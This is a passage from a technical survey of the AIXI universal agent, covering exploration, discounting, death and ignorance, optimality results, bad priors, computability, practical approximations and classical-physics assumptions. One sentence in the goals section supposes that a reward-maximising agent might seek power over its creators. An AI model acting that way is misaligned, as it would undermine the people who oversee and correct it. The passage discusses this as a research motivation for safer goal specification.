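The average over environments may stand outside if the policy is fixed beforehand. Writing $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, AIXI maximises

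$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

over all policies $\pi$. The same $\pi$ has to serve in every environment, and it can treat two environments differently only once their percepts differ. Perrier's value function for QAIXI itself has this form, and the quantum Bellman equation builds on it. The misplaced sum therefore looks like a slip in restating the classical formula, rather than a part of the quantum proposal.

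### Why exploration needs no extra rule

Many learning agents explore because their designers add a rule that makes them. The agent AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, for example, picks a random action with a fixed probability in every cycle. AIXI has no such rule. It pulls lever L in the example above because the information it gains raises the reward it expects later, which the formula already counts.

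The same thing happens when a trial gives only partial information. Suppose lever A pays one coin with a known probability of 0.54. Lever B pays one coin with an unknown probability, and the agent considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. By Laplace's rule, B's first pull pays with probability 1/2. Its second pays with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. With two cycles left, pulling A twice is worth 1.08. Trying B first, and returning to A if it fails, is worth

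$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.54\approx1.10.$$

The agent tries B, although A pays more on average. With only one cycle left it would choose A.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem. The standard Bayesian solution maximises expected reward under the prior, and Hutter notes that it is widely regarded as optimal. He argues that AIXI is optimal by construction in the same sense, with $2^{-K(\nu)}$ in place of the uniform prior. This argument is only as good as the prior, which also determines how much AIXI explores.

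The perilous machine and its harmless twin, whose lever 2 always pays two coins, show this dependence. Let $q$ be the weight that the agent gives to the harmless machine, and let there be three cycles. The recursion gives the following policy:

- If $q$ is above 3/7, the agent pulls lever 2 at once.
- If $q$ is between 1/3 and 3/7, it first collects a coin from lever 1 and tries lever 2 a cycle later, when it has less to lose.
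- If $q$ is below 1/3, it leaves lever 2 until the last cycle.

In the last case the agent learns too late to use what it finds out, even if the machine is harmless and would have paid 6 coins. The planning is still sound, because the risk of a trial that may end everything can outweigh the value of the information.

### Horizon and discounting

The designer has to choose how many cycles count towards the reward the agent maximises. An agent that maximises only its next reward will miss rewards that take preparation. In Hutter's example of chess with a reward only for winning a game, an agent that looks one move ahead has no basis for choosing between most moves. It would still play badly if it also received rewards for capturing pieces.

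The agent can plan over a fixed lifetime $m$, as in the formula, or over a moving horizon that always covers the next $h$ cycles. With a moving horizon, the agent can make plans that it never carries out. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward only once, when the agent first pulls a lever. If it does so in cycle $t$, it receives $1-1/t$. With a fixed lifetime, the best policy is to wait until cycle $m$ and receive $1-1/m$. With a moving horizon of two cycles, pulling the lever in the next cycle always gives a larger reward than pulling it now, so the agent waits forever and receives nothing.

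A third option is discounting, which makes later rewards count less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

If the rewards are bounded, this total stays finite even without a last cycle. For $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy in the environment that gives a reward only once is to pull the lever in cycle 4, for a reward of 0.75. The agent sticks to this plan as time passes, because the relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the number of cycles between them.

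Discounting still imposes a horizon, although a gradual one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines the effective horizon as the number of cycles after which the remaining rewards carry at most a fraction $\eta$ of the total weight. For geometric discounting, this is the smallest $H$ with $\gamma^H\le\eta$, which is 459 cycles when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.01$.

An impatient agent also explores less. In the example with levers L and R and no last cycle, AIXI pulls a lever if $\gamma$ is above 0.2 and plays safe forever if $\gamma$ is below 0.2. The agent with the misplaced sum plays safe for every $\gamma$. The horizon or discount and the universal machine are adjustable parameters of AIXI, although Hutter calls it a theory without any.

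### Missing probability: death or ignorance

When the percept probabilities in $\xi$ sum to less than one, the recursion counts no reward for the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is equivalent to moving into a state where every later reward is 0. If the missing probability is the chance of death, the formula assigns death a value of zero.

This makes the agent sensitive to where zero lies on the reward scale. When probabilities add up to one, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But suppose the perilous machine charges 3 coins per cycle, so that lever 1 brings −2 and lever 2 brings −1 when it pays. Using Wyeth and Hutter's weights, $2^{-t}$ for cycle $t$, pulling lever 1 forever is worth −2, and pulling lever 2 forever is worth −1/3. The agent prefers lever 2 because it loses nothing more once the interaction ends. Earlier work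 on death in this framework found such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

For the other reading, ignorance of what follows, Wyeth and Hutter use a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the agent cannot choose between. Each distribution in the set completes $\nu$ by spreading the missing probability in some way over the possible continuations. The agent then needs a rule for acting on a whole set. They study the Choquet integral, which for a utility $f\ge0$ is

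$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

This equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst case.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case after a stop is a reward of 0 forever. The Choquet integral then equals AIXI's usual value, so interpreting a stop as death or as worst-case ignorance leads to the same actions. The two interpretations differ when the lowest possible reward is above zero. On the original perilous machine, where every payout is one or two coins, the worst continuation pays one coin per cycle. Pulling lever 2 forever is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which beats lever 1, worth 1 under both interpretations. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which actions the worst-case value favors, because it also lowers the worst case by that constant.

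Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism and suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead.

### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter need these distinctions because they replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each complete history. They do this partly for safety. A reward maximiser might seek power over its creators, whatever form of reward they give it, so it may be better for users to specify the goal directly. The framework also covers agents with no external goal, such as the knowledge-seeking agents of the computer scientist Laurent Orseau. These agents value surprise itself, whereas AIXI explores only to gain later reward.

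Some utility functions have no best policy. In the environment that gives a reward of $1-1/t$ once, an agent with no discounting and no last cycle can always do better by waiting one more cycle, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous, and they prove that every continuous utility function has an optimal policy. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility as closely as one likes. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because the distant future contributes little. A utility that is 1 if the agent pulls a lever infinitely often and 0 otherwise is not continuous, since no finite beginning settles whether that will happen.

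On the death reading, $u$ must also assign a value to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter show that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the missing probability after a history is the probability of ending there. The value of a policy is its expected utility under this distribution. The worst-case rule is the special case in which an ended history has the utility of its worst possible continuation. A designer can also give death a higher or lower utility than that.

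The worst-case rule has a computational advantage. If $u$ is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that this does not directly improve on known results about approximating AIXI, because the agent cannot tell from estimates that can only rise which of two actions will end up with the higher value.

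## How good is AIXI, and how closely can it be approximated?

AIXI maximises expected reward under the mixture $\xi$, but it acts in the true environment $\mu$. Theorems about its quality compare its reward, in one environment or across the whole class, with the reward other policies could get. In these theorems, rewards usually lie between 0 and 1 and value is the discounted total reward divided by the sum of the discount weights, so an agent that receives reward 1 in every cycle has value 1.

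### The highest average score

By definition, no policy has a higher value under $\xi$ than AIXI. This property, called Bayes-optimality, holds for any choice of weights, but it does not guarantee that AIXI does well in a particular environment. Suppose that in one environment, pulling lever 1 first gives reward 1 forever and pulling lever 2 first gives reward 0 forever, and that a second environment swaps the levers. Any agent that always starts with the same lever gets no reward in one of the two.

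In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the average itself as a measure of intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy $\pi$ is its value at the start of its life in each environment, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi.$$

AIXI has the highest possible score, and a policy that minimises expected reward has the lowest. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class of environments includes one that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives a reward of 0.

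No computable policy reaches the top score, but some come arbitrarily close. A policy can store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ cycles in a table and do anything afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table that covers the effective horizon of 459 cycles brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. Even with two possible percepts per cycle, this table would need about $2^{459}$ entries, and filling it in would require knowing AIXI's actions.

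AIXI also learns the value of its own policy. Along the history that AIXI generates, the difference between $V_\xi$ and $V_\mu$ for that policy tends to zero with probability one. This guarantee does not cover actions AIXI never tries.

### Pareto optimality excludes nothing

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. AIXI has the highest possible weighted average across environments, and all the weights are positive, so a policy that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

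Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, not just AIXI, is Pareto optimal. For example, "always pull lever 2" does not do at least as well as "always pull lever 1" in every environment, because the class contains an environment where starting with lever 1 leads to reward 1 forever and starting with lever 2 leads to reward 0 forever.

The general proof works the same way. If two policies differ in value anywhere, there is a first history after which they choose different actions. One can build an environment that replays the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes one policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Its program contains only a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policies are not. These environments need only finitely many internal states, so every policy is Pareto optimal in much smaller classes as well.

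### Self-optimisation and traps

A more demanding criterion asks whether an agent eventually does as well as if it had known the environment from the start. Let some policy $\pi'$ generate the history, and let $\pi$ take over at cycle $t$. The policy $\pi$ is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment $\nu$ of the class,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\to0$$

with probability one, where $V_\nu^*$ is the value of the best policy for $\nu$. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. The agent's designer doesn't need to know which policy that is.

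This theorem applies nontrivially to some classes, such as the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state it has left. For this class, if the effective horizon grows without bound, the Bayes-optimal policy's value converges to the optimum whatever positive weights the prior assigns.

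The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising there. Suppose two environments each have two levers, and lever 1 always gives reward 0.5. The first pull of lever 2 leads to reward 1 forever in the first environment and to reward 0 forever in the second. If $\pi'$ has only pulled lever 1, its history is the same in both. A policy that then takes over loses 0.5 in the second environment if it soon pulls lever 2, and loses 0.5 in the first if it never does. Waiting doesn't help, because pulling lever 1 gives no information about lever 2.

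The second environment contains a trap, a low-reward part that the agent cannot leave. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps.

### The dogmatic prior

Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the bound on total prediction error. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Then they define an environment $\nu$ that produces exactly the percepts $\xi$ would produce as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ pays 0 forever, which they call "hell". For a small number $\varepsilon$, the new prior is

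$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight. Now suppose that the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Both parts of the mixture gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so their relative weights have not changed. The environment $\nu$ has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the original mixture has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating from $\pi$ brings 0 in the first case and at most 1 in the second, so it is worth at most

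$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

If following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$ under the original mixture, AIXI follows $\pi$.

For example, let $\varepsilon=0.01$ and let $\pi$ be "always pull lever 1". In the true environment, lever 1 gives a reward of 0.3 and lever 2 gives 0.9. AIXI's Bayesian reasoning is correct, but it starts from a bad prior that assigns a probability of about 99 percent to lever 2 leading to hell. Nothing AIXI observes while pulling lever 1 can lower that probability, so it pulls lever 1 as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

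The same trick can make AIXI do badly at tasks that look easy. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the prior for this $\pi$ then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2. With a horizon of one cycle, AIXI does succeed at this task, because it gives later punishment no weight.

Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions for the Legg–Hutter score:

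- If the score uses one universal machine and AIXI another, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- For any fixed AIXI, there is a version of the score under which it gets almost 0 and some other policy almost 1.
- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a version of the score under which it is almost the most intelligent policy.

They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Its universal machine reads $m$ extra random bits at the start of each program, one per cycle, and swaps the two levers in every cycle whose bit is 1. The swaps in different cycles are independent, so the agent cannot use what it has learned about the levers to predict which one is better now. Every policy then has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

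The indifference prior is easy to dismiss as one nobody would choose, because its machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. The dogmatic prior is harder to rule out. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, adding seven bits to any program for the original machine makes it run on the dogmatic one. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the original needs little more than a description of the original machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which is short if $\pi$ is simple. A seven-bit change raises the bound on Solomonoff induction's total error by about 5, but it can stop AIXI from ever trying the better lever.

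There is no definition of a "natural" machine that would answer the objection. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no nontrivial, machine-independent optimality result for it remains. The result for ergodic processes still holds, but it covers a much smaller class.

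### Agents that explore more

Laurent Orseau had already found in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal: in some computable environments, its value does not approach the optimum even along its own history. This happens because AIXI stops exploring once it expects to gain too little from it. Suppose lever 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and lever 2 gives 0, and AIXI never tries lever 2 again after cycle $T$. A second environment is identical up to cycle $T$, but lever 2 gives a reward of 1 after that. AIXI gets the same percepts in both, so it keeps receiving 0.5 when it could receive 1. The second environment is also computable, since its program only has to contain the number $T$.

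Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Early rewards count most, so the agent has to start collecting them before it knows much, relying on its prior. It then explores too little to correct the prior's bias.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds extra phases of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means its shortfall, averaged over all cycles so far, tends to zero with probability one. This holds for every choice of universal machine.

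Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a simpler method, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
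3. Update the weights and draw again.

AIXI averages over all environments before each action, whereas this agent acts for a while as if one sampled environment were the true one. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred is an environment other than $\nu$. If the best policy for that environment pulls lever 2, the agent pulls it, finds no hell, and permanently rules out $\nu$.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of this agent at cycle $t$ tends to zero in every environment of a countable class, for any positive prior weights. The result does not guarantee that the shortfall eventually stays small along every history. In the proof, the posterior converges along the agent's own history, and the environments that keep substantial weight make nearly the same predictions about what the agent will see. Because each of these environments has a fixed chance of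 being drawn, they must also make nearly the same predictions about the consequences of each other's best policies. The best policy for a drawn environment is therefore nearly the best for the true one.

This result is less useful when the environment contains traps. The definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and inside a trap even the best policy may earn nothing. An agent that walks into such a trap and stays there is therefore asymptotically optimal. BayesExp also has to explore with actions that it considers very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. A Thompson-sampling agent on the perilous machine would eventually draw the harmless twin and pull lever 2.

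Regret does count such mistakes. It is the total reward an agent loses compared with an informed agent that acted well from the start. Leike and colleagues show that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so the average loss per cycle tends to zero. Their result requires an added assumption of recoverability, which excludes mistakes that do permanent damage. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because no agent can learn about a trap safely if the only way to learn is to enter it. Thompson sampling thus shows that Bayesian methods can sometimes overcome a bad prior, but the result doesn't extend to AIXI, which is a different agent.

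### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but a procedure can eventually reach the right answer by starting with "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if it halts. A problem is limit computable if it has a procedure whose answers eventually settle on the correct one, although the user may not be able to tell when they have settled.

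Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder. No limit-computing procedure can do this for every program, but one could with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that answers every halting question. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how many levels of oracle they require. Its class $\Delta^0_1$ contains the computable problems, and $\Delta^0_2$ contains the limit-computable ones. Problems in $\Delta^0_3$ are limit computable with a halting oracle, and those in $\Delta^0_4$ need an oracle one level stronger.

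Leike and Hutter place AIXI in this hierarchy in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Ties are one source of difficulty. To choose the better of two levers, a program can compute their values to more and more decimal places until it finds which is larger. If the values are equal, it will run forever. Either lever would do in that case, but no program can recognise every tie. This problem arises even if the agent knows a computable environment exactly.

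The other source is how some definitions treat histories that end. Hutter's 2005 book takes the expected reward over histories that last until cycle $m$ and then lets $m$ grow, so rewards earned before an ending drop out of the total. Pulling lever 2 forever on the perilous machine is then worth 0, because the interaction almost surely ends. The recursive formula still counts the coins won before the end. Evaluating Hutter's version requires knowing what happens in histories that go on forever, which requires going one level higher in the hierarchy.

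| Agent | Exactly optimal action | Action within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment | $\Delta^0_2$ | computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, discounting, recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, discounting, Hutter's 2005 value | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

The entries are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for a suitable universal machine, no version of AIXI is computable and the last is not even limit computable.

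They regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it. The recursive version meets this requirement if one accepts an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A program can keep its current choice until the estimate for another action is ahead by, say, $\varepsilon/2$. Because the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely often, even when actions are tied. But it may take arbitrarily long to settle, and the program cannot detect when it has.

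BayesExp has these difficulties too, because it relies on exactly optimal policies. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit-computable variant that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### AIXItl and its running time

In his 2000 paper, Hutter also described a computable agent, AIXI$tl$, with limits on the time $t$ and the length $l$ of the programs it considers. (Here $t$ is a number of computation steps, not a cycle.) It searches for the best program whose advice can be justified, rather than trying to approximate the universal mixture directly.

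Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A program could be chosen just because its estimate is too high, so AIXI$tl$ first searches all formal proofs up to a fixed length. It keeps only programs of at most $l$ bits for which it finds a proof that their estimates never exceed their true value under $\xi$. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for at most $t$ steps and performs the action with the highest estimate.

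By this standard, this agent does at least as well as any program within the same limits whose claims have a short enough proof. The comparison excludes programs without such a proof, however well they act.

The running time per cycle is of order $t\cdot2^l$, because there are about $2^l$ programs to run. For programs of only 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times $t$. The search for proofs also takes time exponential in the permitted proof length, although AIXI$tl$ does it only once. Hutter's construction shows that a computable agent can have an optimality property of this kind, but it is too slow to use in practice.

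### The Monte Carlo approximation of 2011

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes a more practical agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces both of AIXI's impossible steps. It uses context tree weighting (CTW), a data compression method, instead of the universal mixture, and Monte Carlo tree search instead of full expectimax.

Context tree weighting writes the history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One model might use only the last bit if that bit is 0, but the last three if it is 1. The method mixes all such models up to a maximum depth, and a recursion updates the whole mixture in time proportional to that depth. Like the universal mixture, it is an exact Bayesian average, but over a far smaller class. The class excludes a machine that pays only after lever 2 has been pulled five times, at any time in the past,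 because some of those pulls may lie further back than the maximum depth.

The tree search samples possible futures from the model rather than going through all of them. It tries actions more often if they have looked promising so far, and estimates the value of each action from the average result.

The test tasks were small games and mazes. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then paper, which is certain to win. Against random play, scissors breaks even and takes three rounds to lose to rock, on average, so the strategy nets one win every four rounds, or 0.25 per round. An agent that plans only one round ahead has no reason to prefer scissors, so the task tests planning as well as prediction.

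The agent also played Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which bluffing helps, and searched for a goal in a four-by-four grid. It could reach optimal play on these three tasks, though with a great deal of computation. The tasks are tiny by current standards, and the result matters mainly as the first evidence that a scaled-down version of AIXI could run.

### Self-AIXI and AIQI

Planning takes more computation than any other part of these agents. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids planning by learning a model of itself. It keeps a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which predicts its own future actions. For each action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike expectimax, it does not maximize over later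 actions. When the agent finds an action better than the one $\zeta$ predicted, it takes that action and updates $\zeta$, so its next estimates start from a better policy.

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee go further in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and predicts only its own return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It computes the expected return for each available action and takes the action with the highest one, except that with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

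The agent cannot add each return to the history immediately, because the return from cycle 100, for example, is known only after cycle $100+H-1$. AIQI therefore uses $N$ separate predictors, with $N$ at least $H$. Each one uses the full history of actions and percepts, but records and predicts returns only in every $N$-th cycle, so all the returns in its record are complete by its next prediction. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over many possible rules for predicting returns.

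Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that with probability one, its value eventually stays within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in every environment of the class. AIXI can't have this property for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, because Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy does. Their theorem doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI takes random actions. As with Thompson sampling, the optimum is the value of the best policy from the agent's current situation, so Kim and Lee's result doesn't rule out AIQI falling into a trap.

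For a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000 and requires at least 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 cycles and 1,307 predictors. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to get within $\varepsilon$.

The theorem also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixtures contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on what AIQI will do, which depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee point to a known solution to this circularity that uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The assumption is standard in this field, but because of it the guarantee does not apply to an ordinary computable agent.

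Kim and Lee apply the same proof to Self-AIXI. They regard some assumptions in the original proof of its optimality as unjustified, and show that these assumptions are unnecessary if the agent also takes occasional random actions.

Because AIQI has no model of the environment, it can do badly when it learns from another policy's behaviour. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's counterexample, each episode lasts several cycles and gives a reward only at the end. Choosing action 1 throughout earns 1, starting with action 1 and then choosing anything else earns 0, and starting with another action earns 0.2. Suppose the history comes from a policy that, after starting with action 1, keeps choosing it in only 10 percent of episodes. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it prefers to start with another action. An agent with a model of the environment could work out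 that choosing action 1 throughout earns 1. AIQI is therefore not self-optimising, even in a case where a self-optimising policy exists.

Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid, with eight runs for each. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward on all three. It doesn't plan, so each decision takes much less computation, and its runs lasted 100,000 cycles, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. On the grid, they also limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 40 simulated futures per decision to keep the running time manageable. The comparison shows that AIQI-CTW saves computation, but doesn't establish that it learns more from each cycle. The experiments used far coarser settings than the theorem requires, such as 9 to 13 levels of return and a minimum exploration rate of 1 percent.

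### AIXI as an upper bound for machine intelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein, Legg, Hutter, Orseau and other colleagues at Google DeepMind treat AIXI as the end point of a scale that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. They call AIXI the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but say it has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare its role to that of thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

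Genewein and colleagues caution that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so its counterpart in today's language models is the architecture and training procedure, not the trained model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised system may still do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tests, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks approaches the full class of computable environments.

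They see a possible link to pretraining, where a large model learns to predict text with as little error as possible. One can view this as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit search and planning. They consider it an open question whether current AI agents do this well enough, or whether models learn to plan implicitly during further training.

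The weaknesses they list include AIXI's uncomputability, its absence from the environments it considers, and the doubt whether an average over all computable worlds is the right measure for systems that have to work in ours. They also accept that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest compensating by collecting as much relevant data as possible. That works against many bad priors, but correcting the dogmatic prior requires data that include deviations from $\pi$ and what happened after them. A record of an agent that always followed $\pi$, however long, does not lower the probability this prior assigns to a bad outcome from deviating.

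## Which of AIXI's assumptions are classical?

Perrier and Bennett argue that AIXI takes its picture of the world from classical physics and classical computing. They list the assumptions in this picture and connect each one to AIXI. Some of these assumptions are part of AIXI's formula, but others are interpretations that the formula doesn't need, so a quantum version could drop them without changing the formula.

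### Perrier and Bennett's list

The assumptions, with identity and persistence merged into one, are:

- Definite states: a system has its properties whether or not anyone measures them.
- Locality: no influence travels faster than light.
- Separability: the agent and the environment are two systems, each with a state of its own.
- Classical randomness: systems evolve deterministically or like a coin toss, and any uncertainty about them is ignorance of the facts.
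- Persistent identity: a system remains one identifiable thing over time.
- Non-contextuality: the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured alongside it.

In this account, each environment $\nu$ has a definite classical state, which the agent may not know. The agent interacts with the environment through local actions and percepts. Observations reveal the environment's properties without changing them, apart from the ordinary effects of the action. The probabilities in $\nu$ are classical and objective. AIXI is a single, persistent algorithm with distinguishable parts, such as memory registers.

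Quantum mechanics differs on every item. A qubit in a superposition has no definite value before a measurement, and the measurement changes its state. An agent and its environment can become entangled, and then neither has a complete state of its own. Identical particles cannot be told apart even in principle. Perrier and Bennett conclude that moving an agent to a quantum substrate changes what kind of thing it is, as well as how fast it computes.

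### What the formula assumes

AIXI's own theorists start from different assumptions. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive Solomonoff induction from four demands on an agent's behaviour, and then extend them to AIXI:

1. The agent must predict by choosing a program for a fixed reference machine.
2. Its choices between bets must be consistent.
3. Its initial choice between programs may depend only on their length and on what is at stake.
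4. It must not abandon a program because of an observation that agrees with the program's output.

None of these mentions space, matter or measurement. The first does refer to classical computing, because the reference machine is a universal Turing machine.

Further assumptions are visible in the formula itself:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

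AIXI's actions and percepts are classical symbols. Its formula takes the maximum over a list of actions, and the sum has one term for each possible percept. A qubit could not replace a percept in this formula, because it has a continuum of possible states and the agent could not determine which one it had received.

The agent can also copy and reread its history. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, a three-cycle plan has 64 possible futures. The formula attaches the same past to each one and compares that past with the output of every program. Perrier and Bennett describe this planning as copying the agent's memory into a scratch register.

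The hypotheses $q$ are programs for a classical machine $U$. Hutter attributes AIXI's ability to deal with any computable environment, deterministic or stochastic, to the universal Turing machine. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute any function that a quantum computer can, so the choice of a classical machine mainly affects program length and running time.

Finally, the agent computes outside the environment. Each program receives the actions as input and does not have to model where they come from. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, calls this model "implicitly dualistic". AIXI could not appear in its own list of hypotheses anyway. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable but the AIXI agent is not, so including environments that contain other AIXI agents requires a larger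 class.

The first six rows of the table are Perrier and Bennett's assumptions, and the last four come from the formula.

| Assumption | Part of the formula that carries it | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definite states | $\nu$, read as a world in a definite state | No |
| Locality | $a_t$ and $e_t$, read as local events | No |
| Separability | Actions enter $\nu$ as inputs | A separate agent: yes. Separate physical states: no |
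| Classical randomness | The probabilities $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ | Ordinary probabilities: yes. Chance as mere ignorance: no |
| Persistent identity | One decision rule and one total $r_t+\cdots+r_m$ | A continuing record and total: yes. Distinguishable parts: no |
| Non-contextuality | $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, read as objective | No |
| Classical symbols | $\max_{a_t}$ and $\sum_{e_t}$ | Yes |
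| Copyable record | The same past in every branch | Yes |
| Classical programs | $U$ and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | Yes |
| Outside computation | $\arg\max$, which no $q$ has to compute | Yes |

### Definite states and preset results

An environment $\nu$ must be chronological and lower semicomputable, but it need not describe a state of the world. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), the first version of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, notes that an environment's probabilities can be an arbitrary function of the history.

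For example, suppose an agent has a qubit that starts in the state $|0\rangle$. The action "gate" applies a Hadamard gate and returns a blank percept, and the action "measure" returns 0 or 1. A short program can give the correct probabilities by counting the gates since the last measurement. If the number is even, the next measurement repeats the last result, or gives 0 if the qubit has not been measured yet. If the number is odd, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

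This rule is definite, but it does not imply that the qubit has a value before the measurement. It also includes the disturbance from measurement. Adding a measurement between two gates changes the sequence of actions, so $\nu$ can assign the final result a different probability without contradiction.

One objection is that each program $q$ in the formula above is deterministic, so it fixes the percept that would follow any series of actions, including those the agent never takes. For the qubit, $q$ could consist of the counting rule followed by a string of random bits, one for each measurement after an odd number of gates, and the results would then exist in advance.

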